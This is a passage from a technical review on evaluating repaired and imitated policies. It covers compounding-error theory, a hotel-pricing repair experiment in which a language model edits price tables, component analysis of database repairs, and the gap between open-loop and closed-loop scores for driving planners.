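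This growth is called *compounding error*, and most of the theory about it comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. The expert corresponds to the benchmark, and the program's error on the recordings is a reference-state score. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) traces the error through three stages. A disagreement about the action changes the next state, these changes accumulate into a different state distribution, and that distribution changes the return. On the track, the chance that Repair A has left the benchmark's path by step $t$ is at most $0.05(t-1)$, or 0.05 for each earlier step. Adding up these bounds over 50 steps gives 61 again.

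Their version has no fixed number of steps. It multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. The gap in return is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average of half the D1 on the expert's states, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. A follow-up, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020), shows that no better dependence on the horizon is possible in the worst case, using an example with two states that a policy can never leave.

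The timing of the disagreements matters too. Swamy and colleagues describe a problem called Cliff, in which one mistake traps the policy for good, and consider a learner that makes all its mistakes at the start. On the 50-step track, such a policy would always slip on the first step, match the benchmark in every later on-track state, and wait once it is off the track. It disagrees with the benchmark in one state out of 50, so its average D1 is 0.04, less than half of Repair A's, and its return is 1. When an evaluator knows only the average D1 over a rollout, the worst case is therefore twice the bound above.

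The own-state version of the lemma gives a tighter bound when the benchmark can recover from mistakes. Swamy and colleagues define a *recoverability constant* $H$, the most that any single action can change the return if the benchmark takes over afterwards. Roughly, it is the number of steps the benchmark needs to undo an arbitrary mistake. The loss is then at most $H$ times the expected number of disagreements on the repaired policy's own states. On the track $H$ is 1, which gives bounds of 32.5 points for Repair A and 2.4 for Repair B. Their true losses are 31.5 and 2.3. The bound for Repair C is 50, though it loses nothing, because the bound counts every disagreement as a mistake.

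None of this helps much if mistakes are permanent. Suppose the vehicle can't return to the track, and both policies wait once they are off it. Repair A's return is still 18.5, but its D1 on its own states falls from 1.30 to 0.04 because it spends most of the rollout off the track, where the two policies now agree. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that in problems where the expert cannot recover, an error in a single state can still produce a loss that grows with the square of the horizon, even if the expert can label every state the learner reaches. Measuring agreement on a policy's own states therefore can't replace measuring its return.

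### When agreement guarantees the outcome

If agreement is perfect, meaning that the repaired policy gives every action the same probability as the benchmark in every state the benchmark can visit, then every difference in the benchmark-state formula is zero. The weights no longer matter, and the average returns are equal. The two policies also start in the same states, choose the same actions and reach the same next states, all with the same probabilities. Every outcome metric therefore has the same distribution under both, including metrics nobody thought to measure. What the repaired policy would do in other states doesn't matter, as long as conditions stay the same.

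This guarantee requires the recorded state to include everything that either policy uses and everything that affects what happens next, including the number of steps left. Otherwise, a repaired policy could charge the right mix of prices in each recorded state but on the wrong days.

The guarantee also covers every state that the benchmark can visit, whereas an evaluator sees only a sample. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) provides a way to account for the states outside the sample. The gap in return between two policies is at most the probability that they would choose different actions at least once in a rollout, multiplied by the range of possible total returns.

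Suppose an evaluator checks 5,000 independent benchmark rollouts and finds no disagreement. With 95 percent confidence, the policies disagree somewhere in fewer than 0.06 percent of rollouts. Revenue per available room in the 100-room hotel lies between 0 and 220 dollars, so the gap would be at most about 13 cents. But the bound weakens quickly once disagreements appear. Repairs A and B would each depart from the benchmark at least once in 92 percent of its rollouts, which gives a limit of 46 points for both.

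Zero disagreement within *regions* does not guarantee this, because a regional score can miss swapped actions, as it did with the hotel's prices. Suppose the track has 25 left bends and 25 right bends, all in one region, and a policy steers the wrong way at every one. Its regional D1 is 0, but it leaves the track at the first bend. If it waits there, as Repair A does, it finishes with one point.

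The lemma shows why the errors cancel in the score but not in the return. Steering left too often at a right bend and too rarely at a left bend are opposite errors in a histogram, but both lower the return, because steering left is worth more than the other actions at a left bend and less at a right bend. Cancelling the errors is justified only if the differences in value between actions are the same in every state of the region. The regions that Zhu and Chang use probably don't meet this condition. They contain 750 table cells each on average and span a wide range of days and stock levels, so the value of a discount is likely to vary considerably within a region.

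### Training a policy to match whole rollouts

Foster and colleagues showed that copying an expert from recordings is often more reliable over long tasks than researchers had for years inferred from the quadratic bound, and that its reliability depends on how the learner is trained. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had earlier addressed the problem with DAgger, a method that runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the answers.

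The older argument first shows that with $n$ recorded rollouts, ordinary training reduces the rate of mistakes per step to roughly $1/n$, times a factor for the complexity of the set of policies it can choose from. It then converts this rate into a loss of return, which multiplies the bound by the number of steps in a rollout. Neither part of the argument can be tightened in general.

Foster and colleagues instead analyse training with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Over a rollout, these penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising the total fits whole rollouts. The training error then controls how often a rollout contains any mistake, and that frequency falls at a rate of about $1/n$, without the extra factor for the number of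 steps.

The proof uses the fact that two policies are equally likely to agree throughout a rollout whichever one chooses the actions, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. An evaluator can therefore measure whole-rollout agreement on the benchmark's states, and the result also holds on the repaired policy's states. D1 per step can differ between the two sets of states. For example, Repair A scores 0.10 on one and 1.30 on the other.

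The result holds only if the expert doesn't randomise, the set of policies the learner can choose from includes the expert's, and the complexity of that set doesn't grow with the number of steps. The last condition usually holds when a single network with the same weights acts at every step. Under these conditions, if every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. If the total reward is limited regardless of length, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with length.

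Without these conditions, the dependence on length can return. When the expert randomises and every step can earn a point, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though it becomes linear if no single action matters much. If each step has a separate rule to learn, learning from recordings alone again requires quadratically many rollouts. And if the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, ordinary training can lose an amount that grows with the number of steps times the total reward.

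In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the learner's loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the tasks got longer, once rewards were rescaled to a common total. The loss rose with length when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

These results are of limited practical use to someone evaluating a repair. They describe how good a policy becomes when a particular training method has enough recordings, but they don't make a given 5 percent disagreement any safer. Many repairs, such as a language model's edits to a price table, also don't come from this kind of training.

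### Actions that vary continuously

The results so far assume that two policies can choose exactly the same action, as they can when a hotel has seven prices. A steering angle or the force on a robot's joint can take any value in a range, and a learned policy will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees $n$ exact values of a smooth function. The learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$ everywhere, but its chance of matching it exactly at a new point is zero. State-by-state D1 would therefore be 2 however close the policies were. Evaluators have to measure the size of the error instead, and also account for the fact that small errors can grow.

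A simplified system from their paper shows how. Let $x_t$ be the vehicle's distance from the path and $u_t$ its correction, with

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t ,$$

where $\rho$ is slightly more than 1 and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert stays exactly on the path, so $x$ is always zero in its recordings and they give no clue to the sign of $\xi$. Near the path, a smooth policy that doesn't randomise behaves like $u=kx$ for some number $k$, so each step multiplies the error by $\xi\rho+k$. Whatever $k$ is, one of the two signs makes this at least $\rho$ in size. If $\rho$ is 1.1, an error of one millimetre becomes 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

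Their main theorem is more surprising because it covers systems in which disturbances die away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The expert is smooth and doesn't randomise. The learner doesn't know the dynamics, cannot experiment, and has to produce a *simple* policy, meaning a smooth one with no memory, whose random noise, if any, doesn't depend on the state. For some problems of this kind, a learner can get a small average error on the expert's states, but any method that produces a simple policy will do worse in operation by a factor that grows like $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling. $1.05^H$ is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200.

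Two different systems can look identical in the expert's recordings but require different actions in states outside them. Each expert stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. If a smooth policy closely copies the expert on the recorded states, its actions in nearby states are largely fixed, and it will amplify errors in one of the two systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues ran standard training methods on such a system. During a single training run, the error on held-out expert data kept falling while the policy's performance in its own rollouts got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable enough to tolerate them.

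The theorem describes worst cases, and several conditions prevent this growth. If the repaired policy itself keeps the system stable, its loss is at most a constant times its average error on the expert's states. The constant depends on how quickly disturbances fade and how sharply the policy reacts to changes in state. In the lemma's terms, with this stability a small change in action causes only a small change in $Q^r$.

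Varied data can also help. If the expert's recorded states spread smoothly over a region, both policies are smooth, and the expert stabilises the system, then for small enough errors the bound grows only linearly with the number of steps. One way to get such data is to add random disturbances while the expert is in control. Policies that are not simple can also avoid the exponential growth, as those that committed to several actions at a time did in the simulations. But if the system is unstable without control, then on some problems every method that learns only from the expert's recordings fails, with a factor that grows like $2^H$.

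### Matching the return without matching the actions

All the guarantees above work by making the repaired policy act like the benchmark. Repair C shows that this can be unnecessary. Viano and colleagues studied whether a learner can match an expert's return without being able to copy its actions. The expert's behavior might be too complex for a small network to copy, or it might be full of arbitrary choices between equally good options.

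OVI uses the own-state version of the lemma. It runs the learner and asks the expert which action it would take in the states the learner reaches. It then goes through a set of candidate functions for the expert's action values, picks the one under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, adjusts the policy to reduce that gap, and repeats. If the expert's true action values are among the candidates, the real gap can be no larger than the largest gap found among them. The learner then comes close to the expert's return with a manageable number of questions, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy.

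The learner needs to be able to question the expert. Viano and colleagues prove that, if the learner knows only that the expert's action values are in its set of candidates, no method can learn efficiently from recordings of the expert alone. In their hardest cases, the number of recordings needed grows with the number of states, even though a rollout has only two steps and there are only two candidate functions. Recordings are enough when the expert is optimal and they cover the relevant states well, a condition the researchers doubt is easy to satisfy in practice.

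In one of their examples, two actions are equally valuable if the expert takes over afterwards, but the expert always picks the same one. A learner that knows only the values has no reason to prefer either, so half the time it picks the one the expert never takes. That action leads to a state missing from the recordings, where the learner may not know what to do. Its loss stays above a fixed level however many recordings it has. Repair C avoids this problem only because brisk leads back to the same on-track states as steady.

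In four standard control tasks, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate an expert with two layers of 64 units. DAgger and ordinary copying did well at the expert's size but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did well even with two units per layer. In a separate artificial problem, OVI reached the expert's return faster than DAgger, but the distance between its rollouts and the expert's did not shrink, so by a measure of resemblance it would have made no progress. This problem favoured OVI, because it had exponentially many optimal policies and the expert followed just one of them.

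## Repair experiments where agreement and outcome came apart

The vehicle on the track is an invented example, but editing programs have produced similar mismatches when repairing a faulty policy. In Zhu and Chang's hotel experiment, the policy that scored best in the benchmark's states earned 9 percent less than the benchmark. Another policy scored worse in those states than the unrepaired policy, but its revenue was within 0.3 percent of the benchmark's.

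### What the editors could see and change

The faulty policy, which always charges 120 dollars, fills 86 percent of the rooms, for a RevPAR of 102.75 dollars. The benchmark fills only 77 percent but charges more, so its RevPAR is higher, at 108.75 dollars.

The policy's price table has 30 divisions for time, 30 for rooms left and 10 for the strength of the market. An editor changes it with patches of up to 16 block edits each. A checking program rejects anything else, so an editor cannot change the simulator, the benchmark or the scoring.

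Zhu and Chang wanted to know whether an editor could repair the policy without knowing what the benchmark would do in any particular state. Before each patch, a program ran the current policy on training seeds and compared its prices with the benchmark's in the 12 regions of time, stock and market. The feedback on each region included both price histograms, the number of decisions in them, the average gap and a suggested direction for the change. It included no revenue or occupancy figures and nothing about the benchmark's rule. An editor could therefore learn that the policy charged 120 too often early in the booking period, with many rooms left and a strong market, but not which of the hundreds of cells in that region needed a higher price.

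The experiment compared three editors. *Diagnostic projection* mechanically converts the regional histograms into a price table, with no search. *Tree search* tries many patches, keeps the five most promising tables at each stage and builds on those; it evaluated 500 candidates. The third editor, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the feedback and proposed one patch at a time. It did 125 runs of 20 patches, each from the starting policy, which produced 2,500 candidates.

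A program chose among the language model's candidates by scoring the best one from each restart on a separate set of 500 training seeds. The score was D1 plus Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The program did not use revenue to choose. Each editor's final policy then ran on the 5,000 held-out booking periods.

### Better agreement, less revenue

| Policy | RevPAR (dollars) | Rooms sold | Average price per room sold (dollars) | Pooled D1 | Episode D1 | Reference-state D1 |
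|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 77.0% | 141.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting policy | 102.75 | 85.6% | 120.00 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Diagnostic projection | 107.90 | 80.2% | 134.54 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 75.8% | 130.45 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language-model editor | 108.47 | 79.6% | 136.21 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |

The starting policy has the same score in all three D1 columns because it has only one price.

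Tree search moved the policy closer to the benchmark by all three versions of D1, but revenue fell. Reference-state D1 dropped from 1.153 to 0.328, which alone would suggest a successful repair. But RevPAR dropped from 102.75 to 98.91 dollars, so the hotel would have earned more with the faulty policy.

The language-model editor had the opposite result. Its reference-state D1 was 1.197, slightly worse than before the repair, yet RevPAR rose by 5.72 dollars, to 0.276 dollars below the benchmark. The paired interval for this gap includes both zero and a loss of 0.6 percent, so the two revenues are close but not necessarily equal.

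Diagnostic projection produces a second false alarm. Its reference-state D1 of 1.108 is barely better than the starting policy's, but its RevPAR is only 57 cents below the language model's. Because this mechanical conversion of the feedback recovers most of the lost revenue, Zhu and Chang don't credit the language model with much extra revenue and instead emphasise its lower episode D1.

Sampling error is too small to explain these reversals. The 95 percent interval for reference-state D1 runs from 0.322 to 0.340 for tree search and from 1.188 to 1.207 for the language model. D1 ignores the size of a price gap, but this makes little difference, because Wasserstein distance, which accounts for size, gives the same rankings. In the benchmark's states, tree search is 6.04 dollars from the benchmark and the language model is 16.69 dollars away. The pooled distances are 3.66 dollars for tree search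 and 6.05 dollars for the language model. The language model is closer only within individual booking periods, at 10.37 dollars, compared with 15.18 for tree search and 11.23 for projection.

The Wasserstein figures also suggest that tree search lost revenue by using roughly the right prices on the wrong days. Its mix of posted prices was 3.66 dollars from the benchmark's, so the average posted prices can't have differed by more than that. Yet its average price per room *sold* was 10.86 dollars lower. Compared with the benchmark, it must have charged low prices more often on days when many guests booked and high prices more often on days when few did. The language model's policy departed from the benchmark in a less costly way. It sold more rooms at a somewhat lower price, and the two effects on revenue nearly cancelled.

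### More search and misleading feedback

Tree search evaluated a fifth as many candidates as the language model, so it might have needed more time. To check this, Zhu and Chang ran two more search programs without a language model, with a limit of 2,500 candidates. One chose regions to edit at random, and the other used the feedback to decide where to edit.

They also ran a placebo test on the language model. The feedback kept its usual format, but a program shuffled its contents among the regions, so a description of one region's errors could appear under another region's label. Selection still used the true comparison with the benchmark.

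| Policy | Candidates evaluated | RevPAR (dollars) | Pooled D1 | Episode D1 | Reference-state D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in random regions | 2,461 | 93.90 | 0.090 | 0.883 | 0.680 |
| Search guided by feedback | 2,461 | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| Shuffled feedback, best behavioural score | 200 | 94.30 | 0.294 | 0.919 | 1.485 |
| Shuffled feedback, best held-out revenue | 200 (same run) | 102.60 | 0.456 | 0.873 | 1.316 |

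With the larger budget, both search programs matched the benchmark's overall price mix much more closely than the language model did, but they still earned less than the policy they were meant to repair. Three separate searches ended with better scores on every version of D1 but lower revenue, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the original tree search's result.

The placebo policy with the best behavioural score had a pooled D1 of 0.294, close to the 0.266 of the policy made with true feedback, but their RevPARs differed by 14 dollars. The placebo's much smaller budget probably explains little of that gap, because the best policy from the main run's first five restarts, or 100 patches, had already reached 105.50 dollars. The comparison favours the other placebo policy in the table, because Zhu and Chang picked it after seeing the held-out revenues, but it still earned no more than the starting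 policy.

Reference-state D1 can sometimes be used to detect a bad policy, and an evaluator using it would have caught the placebo failure. The policy with the best behavioural score has the worst reference-state D1, at 1.485, and nearly the lowest revenue.

### Which scores tracked revenue

Zhu and Chang don't report how well each version of D1 tracks revenue overall, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. For each version, one can rank the eight policies other than the benchmark from the lowest D1 score to the highest, rank them again from the highest RevPAR to the lowest, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

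The rank correlation is −0.21 for reference-state D1, −0.52 for pooled D1 and +0.55 for episode D1. By the first two measures, policies that were more similar to the benchmark tended to earn slightly less.

These results are statistically weak. With eight policies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and none of the three correlations does. The policies are also not a random sample of repairs. Two came from the same placebo run, and one of those is in the table because of its revenue. The starting policy also strongly affects the correlations, since it has the highest episode D1 but the third-highest revenue. Without it, the correlation for episode D1 rises to 0.86, while the other two stay negative.

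Pooled D1 did worse than the score on the benchmark's states, even though it is computed from each policy's own rollouts. This suggests that the choice of states was not the whole problem. Pooled D1 probably did worse because a policy can match the benchmark's overall mix while charging high prices at the wrong times. Episode D1 detects part of this error, which may be why it tracked revenue better.

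Selection could also have weakened pooled D1 as a predictor. The search programs looked for tables whose price mixes resembled the benchmark's, and a score usually becomes less informative once a program has optimised it. The selector that chose the language model's final policy also used only resemblance, but it compared only the language model's own candidates. If it had compared the final policies from all the editors, it would probably have chosen the guided search's policy, which had a pooled D1 of 0.074 and a RevPAR of 99.70 dollars.

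### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Zhu and Chang conclude that, in their simulator, a policy's resemblance to the benchmark in the benchmark's states is neither sufficient nor necessary for earning as much as the benchmark. The evidence that it is not necessary is stronger than the evidence that it is not sufficient, because reference-state D1 compares price mixes within regions rather than individual prices.

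A regional score can understate disagreement but cannot overstate it, so the language model's score of 1.197 means that its policy and the benchmark charge different prices on at least 60 percent of the benchmark's days. The policy still earned almost as much as the benchmark, which shows that close agreement wasn't necessary for a good outcome.

The same property weakens the conclusion for tree search, because swapped prices within regions might explain its low score. Perfect agreement in every state would guarantee the benchmark's revenue, so the open question is how far tree search was from perfect agreement.

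The performance difference lemma gives a rough answer. Tree search's policy earned 984 dollars less per booking period than the benchmark. If its D1 of 0.328 were also the figure from a state-by-state comparison, the two policies would disagree on 16.4 percent of the benchmark's days, or about 4.9 days out of 30. Under the lemma, the entire loss comes from those days, so each disagreement would have to cost an average of 200 dollars, including its later effects.

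That seems too much for a hotel that takes in about 360 dollars on an average day. The starting policy disagrees with the benchmark on 17.3 days and loses 600 dollars, or about 35 dollars per disagreement. Grouping doesn't affect this figure, because the policy has only one price. Effects on later revenue are probably modest as well. Both the benchmark and tree search leave about a quarter of the rooms unsold on average, so selling one room too many today will often cost nothing later.

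More likely, tree search's policy disagrees with the benchmark on far more than five days, and the disagreements cancel within regions. This would also fit with its low prices falling on busy days. A histogram-matching search needs the right number of high prices, but it can put them in the wrong cells.

If so, the false pass in this experiment comes at least partly from grouping and doesn't show that state-by-state agreement with a benchmark can mislead. Measuring the state-by-state D1 between tree search's policy and the benchmark on the benchmark's 150,000 held-out days would largely settle the matter. A result near 0.328 would mean that the policy agrees with the benchmark on most of those days and that a few disagreements make the outcome much worse. A result well above 1 would mean that grouping hid most of the disagreement.

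An evaluator could then repeat the comparison on the days that tree search's policy reaches in its own rollouts, because the benchmark is a rule that can supply a price for any state. If the policy and the benchmark disagreed little in the benchmark's states but a lot in the policy's own, the result would match Repair A on the track, where the fault lay in states the benchmark never visited. None of the published scores isolates that effect, because reference-state D1 and pooled D1 differ in grouping as well as in states.

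Each cell of the price table covers three or four stock levels and a range of market conditions, so even the best possible table would sometimes disagree with the benchmark. The evaluator should calculate this minimum disagreement and report it alongside the result. The evaluation itself would take little work, because Zhu and Chang's scoring script already replays every saved policy in the benchmark's states. The files they released with their later study of policy components also include the simulator's source code.

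Zhu and Chang (2026) also show in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?* that grouped records can miss faults. They planted faults that moved some of a component's prices by one step and looked for a consistent change in its grouped prices. No fault produced a consistent change when the altered cells received about 15 percent of the component's normal visits, but every fault did when they received about 95 percent. The share of visits affected predicted detection much better than the share of cells altered, so the number of cells a repair edits is a poor guide to how visible its effects will be.

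The repair experiment is also limited to one simulator, one benchmark and one main run of the language model. DeepSeek's service doesn't let users set a random seed, so a second run might produce a different policy. The unequal search budgets make it hard to say which editor is best, but they matter less for the disagreement between scores, because tree search's policy has a low reference-state D1 and low revenue regardless of how much search produced it.

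### Copying a rival whose stock is hidden

Two measures of agreement can also conflict, as they did when Zhu and Chang trained a program to copy a rival hotel's prices. One version always charged the most likely price, and another drew prices at random according to their predicted probabilities. The first matched the rival's price on more days, but its overall mix of prices was less like the rival's. Both measures come from the same evaluation runs, so the choice of states cannot explain the conflict.

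The cause is that the rival raises its price as its rooms run out, but the program does not observe how many rooms the rival has left. Suppose that, across situations the program cannot tell apart, the rival charges 120 dollars 70 percent of the time and 140 dollars the rest. A program that always charges 120 dollars matches the rival 70 percent of the time, but its price mix has a D1 of 0.6. If the program instead chooses between the two prices independently at random, with the same 70 percent chance of charging 120 dollars, it reproduces the mix exactly but matches the rival on only 58 percent of days (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

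This kind of ambiguity was common in the simulator. Zhu and Chang grouped 300,000 simulated days by what the program could see, including the rival's last three prices. In the groups with enough data, the rival charged the group's most common price on an average of 77 percent of days. In a companion analysis, they also gave a similar prediction program the rival's remaining stock, and its accuracy rose from 76.9 to 95.5 percent.

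With random draws, the copying hotel's RevPAR was $0.22 above the rival's. When it always chose the most likely price, the gap grew to $1.84, and the copying hotel also filled more rooms than the rival. Zhu and Chang count this as a worse result because their goal was to reproduce the rival's way of pricing. An owner who only wanted to outearn the rival would presumably prefer it.

A bidding task in the companion paper has the same structure. An expert bids for advertising slots while keeping track of its remaining budget, which the copiers cannot see. A copier that always makes the likeliest bid gets a value of 0.475 per step, close to the expert's 0.482. But it makes the expert's favourite bid 60 percent of the time, against 43 percent for the expert, and the distance between its bid mix and the expert's is 0.355. A copier that draws its bids at random cuts that distance to 0.013, but its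 value is slightly lower, at 0.467. An evaluator who ranked the two copiers by how closely their bid mixes matched the expert's would therefore choose the one with the lower value.

The hidden-information problem wouldn't affect the state-by-state check of tree search, because the benchmark in the repair experiment sets its price from the time, its own stock and the market, and the evaluator can record all of these.

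### Correcting half of a repair

In the hotel, a wrong price can affect later states. A database repair happens only once, so there are no later decisions for an error to affect. Even so, Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, found that greater agreement could make the outcome worse. They studied repairs with two parts, choosing which records to change and deciding how to change them.

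The researchers planted six faults in a database of about 600,000 transaction records. One fault, for example, increased the amounts by 34 percent for one combination of shipping mode and handling instruction. Three language models proposed repairs based only on summary reports of how the damaged database differed from the healthy one. Each model tried every fault three times with each of two versions of the reports, for 108 repairs in total.

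Because Ye and Hu had planted the faults, they knew an exact reference repair for each. They ran every proposed repair in four versions from the same damaged database:

- the model's records with the model's change;
- the model's records with the reference change;
- the reference records with the model's change;
- the reference records with the reference change.

They scored each version by its recovery rate,

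$$R=\frac{J_0-J_p}{J_0-J^*},$$

where $J_0$ is the error in the summary reports before the repair, $J_p$ is the error after the version being tested, and $J^*$ is the error after the full reference repair. A rate of 1 is as good as the reference, 0 means no improvement, and a negative rate means that the repair did harm.

Replacing the model's change with the reference change, while keeping the records the model had selected, lowered the recovery rate by more than 0.01 in 17 of the 108 repairs. In all 17, the model had selected records that the fault hadn't affected, and in 16 it had also selected every record that needed fixing.

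In one of their examples, the fault had raised the amounts in 21,233 records by 34 percent. The model selected those records along with 64,755 healthy ones, about three times as many, and multiplied all the amounts by 0.923. Using the correct multiplier, 0.746, on the same selection would repair the damaged records completely but cut the healthy amounts by a quarter. The model's multiplier leaves the damaged amounts about 24 percent too high but lowers the healthy ones by only 8 percent.

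The model's multiplier of 0.923 also has some basis. If damaged and healthy records had similar amounts before the fault, multiplying all 85,988 amounts by 0.923 would almost exactly restore their combined total. The change is reasonable for the records the model chose, but it should have chosen a different set, for which 0.923 is a poor multiplier.

An evaluator who counted the parts of a repair that matched the reference would have scored all 17 altered repairs higher than the originals. How much the right multiplier helps depends on which records it changes. Action values on the track had a similar problem, because the harm from a slip depended on what the policy did next.

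Ye and Hu found a starker case in a traffic simulation, where models had to correct the number of trips between pairs of places. In six of 114 repairs, replacing either of the two parts alone with its reference version lowered the recovery rate by more than 0.01, but replacing both raised it, because the errors in the two parts had partly offset each other.

An error in one part of a repair can also hide a good choice in another. In 54 traffic repairs that selected too few pairs of places, the average recovery rate was 0.11. Trying 28 multipliers on the same pairs and keeping the best raised it to 0.44, but applying the model's original multiplier to the correct pairs raised it to 0.79. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome might have rejected a useful multiplier.

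The database result comes mostly from DeepSeek-Flash, which accounts for 15 of the 17 cases. Kimi K3 accounts for the other two and GLM-5.3 for none. DeepSeek-Flash has more cases mainly because it selected too many records far more often than the other models did. The 108 repairs also share only six faults, so 17 in 108 isn't a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. A naturally occurring fault may have several good repairs, and the apparent effect of moving toward the reference would depend on which one the evaluator chose as the reference.

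## Driving systems scored on recorded drives and in simulation

Researchers have measured the gap between the two kinds of score most thoroughly in driving. Recordings of human drivers supply the benchmark's states, and a simulator can run the policy in closed loop on the same roads. nuPlan, a widely used dataset and simulator, turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second scenarios. The policies tested there, called *planners*, take in the road, the traffic and the car's own motion, sometimes as raw camera images, and output the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

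### Distance from the human's path

In the usual open-loop test, the planner produces a path from a moment in a recorded drive, and the score is the average distance in metres between that path and the one the human driver took. This is a reference-state evaluation with the human driver as the benchmark policy. It uses distance instead of D1 because D1 doesn't suit continuous actions such as steering.

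The planner also outputs a whole path, up to eight seconds long in nuPlan, whereas the hotel policy output a single price. A car normally follows only the start of each path before the planner replaces it, so much of an open-loop score can depend on movements the car would never make.

In nuPlan's closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planner's path, and the planner then computes a new path from wherever the car ends up. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A planner gets a higher closed-loop score for making progress, staying on the road, driving comfortably and avoiding collisions that would be its fault.

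In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on recorded drives and in simulation, using 1,118 scenarios. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
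| PDM-Closed | 44 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other vehicles, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner in the study. In closed loop, its small errors moved the car off the human's path, and the network then extrapolated from those errors, in one example driving the car off the road.

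PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that generates 15 candidate paths by combining five speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the best. Its closed-loop score of 92 somewhat overstates how well it drives, because it chooses paths with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. Rule-based planners can also score badly in open loop for choices that do no harm. In another example from the study, the IDM planner took a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, but the distance between the two lanes lowered its score.

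PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without any change in how it drives. It uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds, and a neural network adjusts the rest to look more like a human's. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of any path, so the adjustment doesn't affect where the car goes. The two planners have the same closed-loop scores, but PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is 40 points higher. The choice of states can't explain that difference, because the two planners would drive the same way in any state.

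Replaying the human's drive gives a perfect open-loop score by definition. It also scores well in closed loop when the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, but its score falls to 80 when they react. Perfect agreement guarantees the benchmark's outcome only if conditions stay the same. When the other vehicles react, the traffic changes and the replayed car cannot respond.

Dauner and colleagues also tested something close to a repair. They changed only the IDM planner's maximum acceleration, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared. Its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54, so choosing by open-loop score would have favoured the setting that performed worse in closed loop.

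### Scoring where the path leads

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that keeps the recorded states but replaces distance with a measure of results. The planner receives a real recorded moment, including camera images, and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulator then moves the car along this path on a map, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no further information during the four seconds. Its score for that moment, called the PDM Score, is

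$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. EP is the car's progress along its route, as a share of the progress that PDM-Closed's search estimates it could safely make. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe margin from a collision, and C measures comfort. A path that differs from the human driver's loses no points if it is just as safe, quick and comfortable.

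In terms of the performance difference lemma, the PDM Score estimates some of the action values that a distance metric omits. But it covers only four seconds and doesn't measure how the planner would respond to the situation its own path creates.

Most recorded moments are also so easy that they don't help tell planners apart. On unfiltered recordings, a planner that only held its speed and direction scored 79 percent, while the human scored 91 percent. After the developers removed scenes that this planner could handle and scenes where the human scored badly, the planner scored 22 percent and the human 95 percent. Scores on a reference-state test can therefore depend heavily on which states the evaluator keeps.

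### Eight systems on two benchmarks

Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop on 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. Each route involves a difficult situation with other traffic. A planner's driving score is the share of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

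In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results to see which open-loop scores predict this driving score. For seven systems with a measured distance from the recorded path, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score. If a smaller distance means better driving, the correlation should be negative, but one this weak could easily be chance. The figures in their table give an even weaker correlation, about −0.14.

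For eight systems with a PDM Score, the rank correlation was 0.90, which is unlikely to be chance.

| System | PDM Score | Bench2Drive driving score | NAVSIM progress (EP) |
|---|---|---|---|
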